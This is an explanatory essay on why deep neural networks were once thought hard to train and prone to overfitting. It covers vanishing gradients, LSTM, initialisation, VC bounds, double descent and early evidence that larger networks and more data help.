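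Now take a chain with one unit per layer and no biases, so that each unit's sum is sₖ = wₖ × σ(sₖ₋₁). Moving back one layer multiplies the gradient by wₖ × σ′(sₖ₋₁), where σ′ is the slope. By the chain rule, moving back ten layers gives

∂E/∂s₁ = ∂E/∂s₁₁ × w₂σ′(s₁) × w₃σ′(s₂) × … × w₁₁σ′(s₁₀)

If every weight is 1, each of the ten factors is at most 0.25, so their product is at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The last layer learns at a normal rate, while the first layer's weights barely change from their random starting values. The later layers then have to use whatever features those random weights produce.

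Hochreiter explains in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* why two obvious fixes don't work. A larger step size speeds up every layer equally, so the first layer still learns a million times more slowly than the last. Larger weights push the sums into the range where the sigmoid is nearly flat. For example, if the previous unit's output is 0.5, a weight of 1 multiplies the signal by about 0.24, while a weight of 8 multiplies it by only 0.14. Any weight smaller than 4 always shrinks the signal.

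In a full layer, signals arrive along many paths and may add up, offsetting some of the shrinkage, or cancel out. The factors can also be larger than 1, in which case the gradient explodes and the training steps become extremely large. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, describe vanishing and exploding gradients as the two well-known problems in training recurrent networks.

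### Remembering one bit

Recurrent networks suffered most, because each step in a sequence acts as another layer. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, observed in his diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), that in a typical randomly chosen network, an input from the distant past has very little influence on the present state. Backpropagation therefore doesn't detect that the old input contributed to the result. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, called this the fundamental problem of deep learning and wrote that it had motivated all of his group's later research on the subject in the 1990s and 2000s.

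Hochreiter's later paper shows that training can fail even over short delays. In one task, a network had to read a string of symbols and then repeat the first one. With a delay of four steps, a standard training method succeeded in up to 78% of runs, after about a million training sequences. With a delay of ten steps, it never succeeded, even after five million.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, reduced the problem to a single unit that has to store one bit. The unit feeds its output back to itself through a weight w and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at its centre. If w is greater than 1, the unit has two resting states, one positive and one negative, so its sign can store the bit. With w at 1.25, the resting outputs are about 0.71 and −0.71. Near either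 of them, a small disturbance shrinks to about 62% of its size at each step, which protects the stored bit from noise.

But a gradient measures how much a small change in the past affects the present, and that effect shrinks at the same rate. After 20 steps, only about 0.00007 of it is left. Bengio and colleagues proved more generally that a network holding information securely in such resting states can't efficiently learn by gradient descent what to store in them. In their experiments, training usually failed on long sequences even though it only had to adjust the first few inputs to this one unit.

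This objection is stronger than the one about the sigmoid's slope, because replacing the sigmoid with another activation function doesn't remove it. But it assumes that the network keeps its memory stable by damping disturbances.

### Keeping the product near one

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, found another way to protect the memory. The network they designed, known as LSTM, contains memory cells that keep their old value and add to it:

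new cell value = old cell value + gate × new input

Since the cell passes its old value on unchanged, the factor for each step back in time is exactly 1, and multiplying a thousand of these factors still gives 1. The gate is a unit with its own learned weights and an output between 0 and 1. When its output is near 0, the gate keeps irrelevant inputs out, so the cell doesn't need to damp them afterwards. Hochreiter reports that LSTM learned to repeat the first symbol after a delay of 100 steps in every run, after about 5,000 sequences. On a harder task it managed delays of 1,000 steps.

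Part of the solution for ordinary deep networks was to choose better random starting weights. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, examined the common practice of drawing each weight uniformly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. This gives the weights a variance of 1/(3n). Each layer multiplies the signal's variance by n times the variance of the weights, which equals 1/3 in this case. Over ten layers, the typical size of the signal shrinks by a factor of 243, even if the units' slopes are all 1. Glorot and Bengio proposed a weight variance of 2/(n + m), where m is the number of units in the next layer. When the layers are the same size, this keeps the signal's variance constant and makes the range of starting weights about 1.7 times as wide.

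They tried it on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. The task was to name the shapes in computer-generated images.

| Curve and starting weights | Test error on shapes | Test error on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, old range | 82.6% | 2.2% |
| Tanh, old range | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| Tanh, new range | 15.6% | 1.6% |

The difference barely shows on the digits, so researchers who relied on them for testing could easily have missed how much the curve and the starting weights matter.

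The product of small slopes doesn't fully explain why the sigmoid failed on the shapes. Early in training, the last hidden layer's outputs fell to nearly 0, where the sigmoid is flat, which blocked the signal to all the layers below. A network with four hidden layers slowly recovered, but one with five never did. The calculation about starting weights applies only at the beginning of training, and Glorot and Bengio admit that many of their observations remain unexplained.

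A simpler change is to replace the S-curve with a rectified linear unit, which outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 when the unit is on, so along any path of active units only the weights can shrink the signal. When the unit is off, the slope is 0 and nothing gets through, but different examples switch on different units. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Bordes and Bengio presented their results with these units as a step towards training deep networks directly, without the preliminary training on unlabelled data that researchers had relied on since 2006.

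Residual connections keep the signal from vanishing across layers, much as LSTM does across time steps. A layer outputs x + f(x) instead of f(x), so each layer multiplies the signal by 1 plus the slope of f. If that slope is 0.01 in each of ten layers, the signal shrinks to 10⁻²⁰ of its original size without residual connections but grows by about 10% with them. This made it possible to train networks with more than a hundred layers.

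### The theorem about one hidden layer

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as you like, if it has enough hidden units. For a function of one variable, this works because the difference between two steep sigmoids, one slightly to the right of the other, is a narrow bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

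Researchers could naturally take this as a reason not to add layers. If one hidden layer can represent everything, a second doesn't expand what the network can do in principle, and it adds another factor that shrinks the gradient.

But the theorem gives no useful limit on how many hidden units a network might need. With ten bumps along each input, a function of two inputs needs a grid of 100 bumps, and a function of 256 pixels needs 10²⁵⁶. Other constructions need far fewer units for many functions, but some functions always need far more units with one hidden layer than with several. One example starts with a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as the input goes from ½ to 1. Two rectified units can compute it. Feeding its output into a second copy produces two peaks, and each further copy doubles the number. Ten layers, with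 20 hidden units in total, produce a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each rectified unit can add only one corner, so the same zigzag needs at least 1,023 units. A zigzag that takes 20 layers and 40 units to produce this way would need more than a million units in a single hidden layer.

This proves that depth saves a great deal on some functions, but it doesn't prove that recognising photographs or speech is one of them. In 2010 Glorot and Bengio wrote only that such tasks "may need deep architectures". The Bell Labs comparison in the 1990s had given some evidence that an extra layer could help, since fully connected networks with two hidden layers made about a third fewer errors than those with one.

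The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them or that a network which fits its training examples will do well on new ones.

### What size alone would have cured

Researchers were wrong to fear poor local minima in large networks, and making a network larger solved that problem. Blum and Rivest's proof and the theorem about one hidden layer were both correct, but neither justified giving up on deep networks.

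Vanishing gradients were a real obstacle to training networks with many layers, and faster computers would not have removed it. Wikipedia's *Vanishing gradient problem* says computing power grew about a million-fold between 1991 and 2015. If each layer cuts the signal to a quarter, and training takes longer in proportion, a computer a million times faster can train only ten more layers in the same time. As a student, Aaronson thought that a million times something that doesn't work still doesn't work, and he would have been right about a sigmoid network with a hundred layers. The fixes needed very little computation, though. A laboratory in 1991 could have widened the range of its starting weights with one line of code.

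## Why did theory say that large networks would overfit?

A network that gets every training example right may only have memorised them. Two mathematical arguments linked this risk to the number of parameters. First, statisticians divided a method's error into bias and variance, and expected variance to grow with the size of the network. Second, Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory set a limit on the gap between training and test error, but that limit is looser for more flexible networks.

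### Bias and variance

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, considered what happens when you train the same kind of network on many different training sets of the same size. For any given input, the trained networks will disagree somewhat. Their bias is the difference between their average output and the best possible answer. Their variance is the average squared distance of the outputs from that average. Then

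average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the best answer for some input is 10. Three small networks, each trained on different examples, are too rigid to reach it and give 6, 7 and 8. Their average is 7, so the squared bias is 9, the variance is about 0.7 and the error is about 9.7. Three large networks can reach 10, but their answers depend too much on which examples they were trained on, and they give 4, 10 and 16. Their average is 10, so the squared bias is zero, but the variance is 24, which makes the error 24.

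In one experiment, Geman and his colleagues used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people and made the task harder by flipping each pixel between black and white with a probability of 20%. They trained each network on 200 digits and repeated this with 50 different training sets for most network sizes. As they added hidden units, bias fell and variance rose, roughly as expected. Longer training had a similar effect. A network with only four hidden units did best on new digits after about 100 steps and then got worse, while its fit to the training digits kept improving.

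More examples reduce variance but faster computers don't, so they concluded that "parallel architectures and fast hardware do not help here". They thought that existing networks were largely inadequate for hard problems in perception, and that learning complex tasks was essentially impossible unless designers built well-chosen biases into the machine. They accepted that a network could approach the best answer by growing along with its training set, but expected this to require prohibitively large training sets. Hinton later gave a fairly similar diagnosis, that the labelled datasets of the time were much too small.

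Geman and colleagues found that variance dipped in their largest networks, which had up to 24 hidden units. A network with 24 hidden units has 6,418 weights, and they had only 200 training digits, so by the simple argument its variance should have been the highest. They attributed the dip to complications in the training, including their decision to stop it early. That was a reasonable guess, especially since the result for 24 units came from only ten runs.

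### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound

The reasoning behind the second argument is easiest to follow when a training procedure chooses from a finite number of classifiers, M. If you pick one classifier in advance and test it on n random examples, its error rate on them will probably be close to its true error rate, for the same reason that opinion polls work. But a training procedure picks its classifier after seeing the examples. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them looks good by luck. If you allow for the worst luck among all M candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

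test error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

LeNet-5 has about 60,000 parameters and was trained on 60,000 images. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, there are 2 to the power of 1,920,000 possible networks, and ln M is about 1.33 million. The square root in the bound is then about 3.3, which guarantees only that the test error is at most 330 percentage points above the training error. This is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

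Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a better way of counting, which also works for infinitely many classifiers. They counted the different ways the classifiers could label the training points, since many classifiers label them identically. The VC dimension, named after them, is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way with two labels, for at least one arrangement of the points. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can separate three points in all eight ways, as long as the points aren't in a row. No arrangement of four points works. For example, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore 3.

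If a class has VC dimension d, the number of ways it can label n points grows only about as fast as nᵈ. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the bound becomes

test error − training error ≤ about √(d / n)

The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least about as large as its number of parameters. For LeNet-5, that makes the VC dimension d roughly equal to the number of training images n, so the gap between training and test error could be as large as 100 percentage points. The Bell Labs group would have needed about 600 million images to guarantee a gap of at most one point, yet they measured a test error of less than 1%.

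The bound was correct, but it has to hold for every possible problem, including one whose labels are chosen by coin toss. On that problem, a flexible network could fit all its training examples and fail on new ones. The labels in handwriting recognition are not random. When the bound on the gap between training and test accuracy exceeds 100 percentage points, it cannot rule out failure on new examples, but it is not evidence that the network will fail.

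People often read it as a warning anyway. Baldi's *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization* describes it as a major tenet of conventional wisdom that a model shouldn't have more free parameters than training examples. *The Effective Number of Parameters*, from the 1991 NIPS conference, says that designers looking for the right network usually started with small ones and then considered larger ones. It was strange to hold this rule while being enthusiastic about support vector machines, which could have millions of weights and only a few thousand training examples. Under the theory, their wide margins made this acceptable, so theorists already knew that the number of parameters could be the wrong measure of flexibility.

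### Doubts at the time

The statistician Leo Breiman thought the field would be better off with far fewer theorems and more scientific inquiry. In *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, Breiman (1995) listed important questions that remained largely unanswered. One was "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" and another was what their effective number of parameters is. He wasn't partial to neural networks. When one identified diseased bones in Mayo Clinic images with 95% accuracy, he pointed out that crude runs of a decision-tree method had reached 96%. Yet in asking his question about overfitting, he assumed that large networks often didn't overfit, three years after Geman and his colleagues had explained why they should.

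In *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* (1996), Steve Lawrence, Lee Giles and Ah Chung Tsoi described a face-recognition network that had many more parameters than training points and did better on new examples than smaller networks. They also used an artificial task for which they knew the lowest possible training error, and backpropagation never reached it in their experiments. The subtitle of their 1997 follow-up, *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, suggested that overfitting might be harder than expected.

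The classical argument has a gap because it assumes that training finds the best fit available. A polynomial of order 20 overfits noisy points from a sine wave, but a network with 50 hidden units, trained on the same points, doesn't overfit much more than one with 10. During training, a large network passes through functions similar to those that smaller networks learn, so stopping early can give much the same result as training a small network.

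In 1998 Peter Bartlett gave this some theoretical support by proving a limit on the gap between training and test error. The limit depends on the size of the weights (the sum of their absolute values at each unit) and not on the number of units. Small weights keep each sigmoid near the middle of its range, where it is almost a straight line, so the network varies smoothly. Training usually starts from small weights and increases them gradually, so a large network may never use most of its flexibility.

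In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) call Bartlett's theorem an important result, but it doesn't apply to the rectified linear units that later became standard. His proof needs units whose outputs stay within fixed limits, and a rectified unit's output has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues also write that later versions that use other measures of weight size don't seem to explain the performance of modern networks either.

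### Networks that memorise random labels

The same paper reports an experiment that made the puzzle much harder to ignore. Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled an aeroplane. They then trained standard networks on these labels without changing any settings. The table gives their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or extra images made by altering the originals. With the true labels, all three networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

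| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the networks got about 10% of new images right, the same as guessing. But they memorised the training labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer than usual. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a network memorised 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

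The Inception network's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 14 points with true labels and by 90 with random ones. The network and the training method were the same both times, so a theory based only on those two things cannot explain the difference. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this result rules out the usual reply, that the networks are actually too simple to overfit. Random labels force the test error up to about 90%. If the networks were simple enough to keep the gap small, the training error would also be high, but it was close to zero.

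Standard precautions against overfitting don't explain most of the Inception network's success either. Weight decay and altered images together raised its test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. The design of the network matters far more. The fully connected network had slightly more parameters than Inception but made more than three times as many errors on new images. This supports the claim by Geman and his colleagues that the right built-in biases matter more than learning as such, since convolution is one of those biases.

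### Double descent

A standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, warns that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly". Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, examined how this advice fits with the success of large networks. They enlarged their models well past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit its training examples exactly. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at the threshold, as the textbooks would suggest. Beyond the threshold it fell again, usually below its previous minimum. They called this pattern double descent.

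Their clearest case is a network that keeps its hidden units at random settings and adjusts only the output weights. They trained it on 10,000 digits. With 10,000 hidden units, it fitted those digits exactly but was useless on new ones. With many more hidden units, it did better on new digits than the best small network.

A calculation with a single training example shows how more parameters can help. Suppose the model has one input, 0.1, and the right answer is 1. The only weight that fits is 10. On a new example with an input of 0.3 and the same right answer, the model gives 3. Now add a second input that is 1 in both examples. Many pairs of weights fit the training example, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.10 and 0.99. With those weights, the model gives about 1.02 on the new example. At the threshold, where the model had as many weights as training examples, the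 only solution needed a large weight. Adding parameters allows many solutions, and a training method that keeps weights small can find one without large weights. For models that are linear in their weights, like this one, gradient descent from zero ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squares.

Belkin and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Each network had ten outputs to fit per digit, or 40,000 numbers in all, so they expected the peak at about 40,000 parameters, or some 50 hidden units, and found it there. To get a clean curve below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one. When they started every network from random weights, the results were noisier, but the two descents were still visible.

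By the same count, the threshold for LeNet-5 would be about 600,000 parameters, ten times as many as it had. The count is rough, since the first zip-code reader got nearly all of its 7,291 training digits right with 9,760 parameters, but it suggests that double descent isn't why LeNet-5 worked. Large networks can generalise well on either side of the peak. Belkin and his colleagues say something similar about ImageNet, where fitting every output exactly might take a billion parameters, more than many successful networks had.

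Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues then demonstrated double descent in modern deep networks and showed that more training data can sometimes make a network worse, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) recounts. This happens because extra examples raise the threshold, the number of parameters at which a network can just fit its training data. A network with 80,000 parameters and ten outputs is well past the threshold with 4,000 examples, but right at it with 8,000.

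The double descent peak is easiest to produce in artificial conditions. A typical demonstration, in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), trains deep networks for up to 4,000 passes on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports Nakkiran's finding that the effect is strongest with wrong labels and weaker when training stops early. Engineers who stop training early may therefore never see the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

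A second fall in test error does not prove that variance has fallen, because bias might be falling faster than variance is rising. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) argues that researchers have to measure the two separately. Its measurements seem to include a peak in variance.

Double descent had been observed decades before Belkin and his colleagues suggested reasons why nobody had noticed it, such as the narrowness of the peak and the habit of stopping early. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that F. Vallet and colleagues had demonstrated it on artificial data in 1989, by varying the number of examples. Manfred Opper and colleagues proved a version of it in 1990, and by 2000 Robert Duin had published very similar curves for real data. Physicists did much of the early work. These studies used linear models, so they didn't establish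 that a multi-layer network trained by backpropagation would behave the same way. But they showed, before neural networks went out of fashion, that error could fall again after a model had more parameters than examples. They also undercut Baldi's claim that the old rule about parameters fails only when you move from shallow models to deep ones.

In some of these studies, linear SVMs had no peak. A researcher comparing the two methods near the threshold would have seen the SVM improve steadily while the other method got worse.

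### Did the theory fail?

In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson asked his blog's readers whether they had foreseen the current AI boom in 2010. Mikhail Belkin answered that of course he hadn't. He wrote that researchers at the time were fairly confident in their grasp of learning theory, and the theory implied that progress like this "should have been impossible" for the foreseeable future, whatever methods people used. He concluded that researchers had vastly overestimated their understanding of the foundations of statistical learning.

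Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, takes the opposite view. Andrew Gordon Wilson, of New York University, argues that existing theory explains both the random-label results and double descent, if you choose the right part of it. VC theory penalises a network for everything it could have learned. Wilson prefers bounds that depend on what it did learn, and the simplest of these changes one term in the formula for M classifiers. Before seeing the data, you give each classifier h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then ln(1/P(h)) takes the place of ln M:

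test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If you give more weight to classifiers with short descriptions, a trained network that compresses to a small file gets a good guarantee, however many parameters it has. If a trained LeNet-5 compressed to 1,000 bytes, the guaranteed maximum gap between its training and test error would shrink from 330 percentage points to about 22.

This bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits of information, which no compression can remove. That alone raises the bound on the gap above 100 points, which is appropriate because the network has learned nothing useful. True labels depend largely on what is in the images, so a network can reproduce them with less information. Wilson cites a bound of this kind for a network with millions of parameters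 trained on CIFAR-10. It guarantees with at least 95% probability that the network's test error is below 16.6%.

He also denies that any of this is unique to neural networks. His example is a high-order polynomial trained with larger penalties on higher-order terms. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and curves only as much as the data require, but it can still fit pure noise. He notes that by 1995 some statisticians were routinely fitting models with more parameters than data points.

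*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) offers an answer to Breiman's question about the effective number of parameters. It counts the directions in which the error has high curvature, because the data determine the parameters only in those directions. A direction with curvature λ counts as λ/(λ + α) of a parameter, where α is a constant that sets the scale. For example, if α is 1, a network with three parameters and curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.001 has about 1.5 effective parameters. Wilson reports that larger networks can have fewer effective parameters after training than smaller ones.

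He calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger networks should find simpler solutions. One suggestion is that as parameters are added, the settings that fit the data and generalise come to vastly outnumber those that fit the data but don't generalise. In one study he cites, researchers drew parameters at random until they found a network that fitted the training examples, and it did about as well on new examples as a network trained in the normal way. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) examines the link with compression, while *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) covers a kind of network used to generate images, in which overfitting can still do harm.

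Wilson is right that no theorem turned out to be false, and Belkin's "impossible" is stronger than anything the VC bound implies. But Belkin is describing what experts concluded from the theory, and he is a reliable source on that. Although the general ideas behind Wilson's bounds are decades old, the informative results he cites for neural networks date from 2017 onwards, so those experts didn't really have them as an alternative. To calculate his bounds, you also have to train a network, measure its training error and compress it. A researcher in 1995 had no formula for predicting whether a network ten times larger would do better, and would have had to train the larger network to find out.

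## Was there evidence before 2010 that larger networks and more data would help?

A few research groups in the 1990s measured how much neural networks gained from more data or larger size. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs found that error fell along a predictable curve as training data increased. In 1998 a group in Berkeley enlarged speech networks and their training data together, and the errors kept falling. The best-known arguments for more data came later from Microsoft and Google and relied on methods without hidden layers.

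### Forecasting a three-week training run

By 1993 the Bell Labs group had 60,000 handwritten digits, and training a new version of LeNet on all of them took three weeks. The design that does best with 10,000 digits may not do best with 60,000, so *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) proposed training each candidate design on several smaller sets and extrapolating its performance to the full set.

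They assumed that as the number of training examples n grows, the test error falls towards a floor, a, while the training error rises towards the same floor:

test error = a + b/nᵅ

training error = a − b/nᵅ

This is a power law, so each doubling of n shrinks the distance to the floor by the same factor. The two errors add up to 2a and differ by 2b/nᵅ, so a few short training runs are enough to estimate a, b and α.

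Suppose a network has a test error of 9% and a training error of 1% with 1,000 examples, and errors of 7% and 3% with 4,000. Each pair adds up to 10%, so the floor is half that, 5%. Quadrupling the data halved the difference, from 8 points to 4, so α is ½. With 64,000 examples the difference should be 1 point, which puts the test error at 5.5%.

The group first tried this on linear classifiers that separated the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, and then on a small fully connected network with ten hidden units. Both followed the formula well. The main test was a LeNet enlarged with extra feature maps, which are sets of units that share weights. From three short runs, Cortes and colleagues predicted that with 60,000 digits the enlarged network would have less than half the test error of the old one. They then trained it for the three weeks, and the measured error agreed well with the forecast.

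Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik co-authored the paper two years before they made their bets about large networks. Vapnik had therefore contributed to a successful forecast that a larger network would do much better with more data.

The formula also implies that a network's error stays above the floor however many examples it gets. On harder tasks, the floor was higher and the error approached it more slowly. Only a change to the network lowers the floor. Enlarging LeNet did this, but the formula doesn't predict how much another enlargement would help. The formula was an early scaling law for data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues later studied this kind of law in modern deep networks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017).

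### Larger networks for broadcast news

The clearest early experiment on network size came from speech recognition. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran an annual competition to transcribe American radio and television news. A typical system had one component that estimated which speech sound was present at each moment and another that searched for the most likely words. The first component was usually a set of bell curves fitted to recordings of each sound, but Dan Ellis and Nelson Morgan, at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, used a neural network.

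Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000) recall in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* that they and others had worried that simple networks with one large hidden layer couldn't easily make use of large amounts of training data. Ellis and Morgan (1999) tested this in *Size matters*. Their networks took in nine successive snapshots of the sound and had an output for each of 54 phonetic categories. They trained 16 networks, one for every combination of four sizes (500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hidden units) and four amounts of speech (from about 9 hours to 74). Enlarging the network in step with the data brought significant gains over the whole range.

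They then doubled both again. *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) gives the results for three of the networks. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The last column shows the error rate when the group averaged each network's estimates with those of a separate set of recurrent networks.

| Hidden units | Training speech | Training time | Word error, alone | Word error, combined |
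|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 hours | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 hours | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 hours | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

Size alone doesn't explain the result in the last row, because the largest network was also trained on more accurate labels. But the grid of 16 networks had already shown the same trend. In his September 1998 talk *Speech Recognition at ICSI*, Ellis said that the project's biggest gain had come from large classifiers and lots of data.

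Ellis and Morgan also asked how best to use a limited amount of training time. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training patterns, so if the time is fixed, a larger network must be trained on fewer patterns. They found that the best ratio was around 25 patterns per parameter. The 74 hours of speech contained about 16 million patterns, which by this rule would suit a network of about 640,000 parameters. The 8,000-unit network had about 2.5 million parameters and only 13 patterns for each, so by the same rule it was too large for its data.

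These results were consistent with the theory of overfitting, since the networks had far more training patterns than parameters. Geman and his colleagues had expected a growing network to need prohibitively large training sets, but the Berkeley group had enough speech data for several doublings. However, Ellis and Morgan reported diminishing returns from each doubling in their largest systems.

### A billion words and a lookup table

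The best evidence about data alone came from text. Michele Banko and Eric Brill, at Microsoft, wanted to improve a grammar checker. Before investing in new algorithms, they tried giving the existing ones much more text. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) tested how well several methods chose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Training examples cost nothing, because any well-edited text already contains the right word. Earlier studies had used less than a million words, while Banko and Brill used a billion and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words.

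A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, first plotted accuracy for training sets of up to a million words. The curve seemed to be levelling off, and the paper acknowledged that this might persuade someone that more text would bring only minor gains. But accuracy kept rising up to a billion words, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase. The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best method trained on one million.

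The ranking of the methods also changed as the training text grew. One method, little more than a lookup table, counted which word had appeared between the same two neighbours in the training text. If that pair did not appear in the text, it used one neighbour alone. This method was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Banko and Brill concluded that researchers had no reason to expect comparisons at a million words to hold for larger training sets. The same doubt applies to the comparisons that had led people from neural networks to support vector machines.

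Banko and Brill's experiments included a perceptron but no network with hidden layers. They are still partly relevant to the scaling claim because the learned models grew with the training text. After training one method on a billion words, Banko and Brill examined its remaining errors and judged that more text might eliminate 57% of them. They judged that another 42% would remain because the method used only nearby words and simple word combinations, which weren't enough to determine the right choice.

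Most language tasks had no free labels. "Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation" (2001) estimated that labeling and checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection by hand would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. The paper also tested having a committee of ten classifiers label the extra text instead. As more of this text was added, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, then fell to 95.9%. Training on the full billion words with correct labels gave 98.8%.

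Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, concluded from work on speech recognition and machine translation that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models". All three worked at Google, which in 2006 had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages. This web text was a million times the size of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English text, but it was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences.

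Halevy and colleagues' main example was the n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short sequences. It needs no human labels, because the text contains the next word. The model mostly memorises, which they considered a good policy for anyone with enough data. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ sequences of five words, and a trillion words of text can contain at most one in every hundred million of them. For the rest, the model has to use counts of shorter sequences.

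The article recommended learning from unlabelled data, which is much more plentiful than labelled data, and, as quoted in a blog post from March 2009, using models that aren't limited to a fixed set of parameters. Neither recommendation favours counting over neural networks. A reader in 2009 could still have taken the article as an argument against neural networks, which were more elaborate than a table of counts and far slower to train on a trillion words.

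### Why so few people changed course

The Berkeley networks improved with size but still did worse than competing systems. In the official evaluation of November 1998, the SPRACH consortium, which used them, had word error rates of 21.7% and 20.0% on two sets of broadcasts. The five leading groups, which included IBM and the French laboratory LIMSI, had between 12% and 16%. A researcher choosing a method for the next year's competition would have looked at these error rates first.

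Enlarging a network also took a lot of computation for the improvement it gave. Doubling the network and its data takes about four times as much computation, and in the Berkeley results it reduced a single network's error by roughly a tenth. Ellis's September talk gives 10% to 20% as the typical gain from adapting a system to each speaker and recording. Adaptation took ingenuity, but it didn't require the three weeks on special-purpose hardware that the largest network needed. Robinson and colleagues count about 10¹⁵ parameter updates in that run. Even at one operation per update, that is over 15,000 times as much computation as it took to train the first zip-code reader. Their recurrent networks ran on different special hardware, which had too little memory for the networks to be made any larger.

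The rival methods benefited from data too. Ellis listed the usefulness of more data among the clear conclusions of the whole competition, and noted that researchers using other approaches had reached similar conclusions about size. A speech researcher could accept all the Berkeley results and still see no special reason to use neural networks. Banko and Brill's results gave even less reason, since a lookup table had improved a great deal with more text.

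Ellis doesn't seem to have concluded that researchers should build larger networks, though that now looks obvious. In that talk, he proposed future research on relying less on grammar and handling sounds other than speech, but didn't propose simply building a larger network. He complained that the competition had prioritised lower word error, when a more scientific approach would study how well systems recognised the underlying sounds.

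These were also narrow tasks. The enlarged LeNet could only read digits, and the speech network could only label sounds. Nobody had shown that halving a network's errors on such a task would make it any better at reasoning or at learning an unrelated skill. People who cared about general intelligence had little reason to read a conference paper on phonetic categories, and most of its readers wanted a better transcription system.

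### What a reader could have inferred in 1999

A reader of both *Learning Curves* and *Size matters* could reasonably have concluded in 1999 that neural networks for reading digits and recognising speech would keep improving for some time if they were made larger and trained on more data. This modest version of the scaling claim already had better support than one would guess from the general opinion of neural networks.

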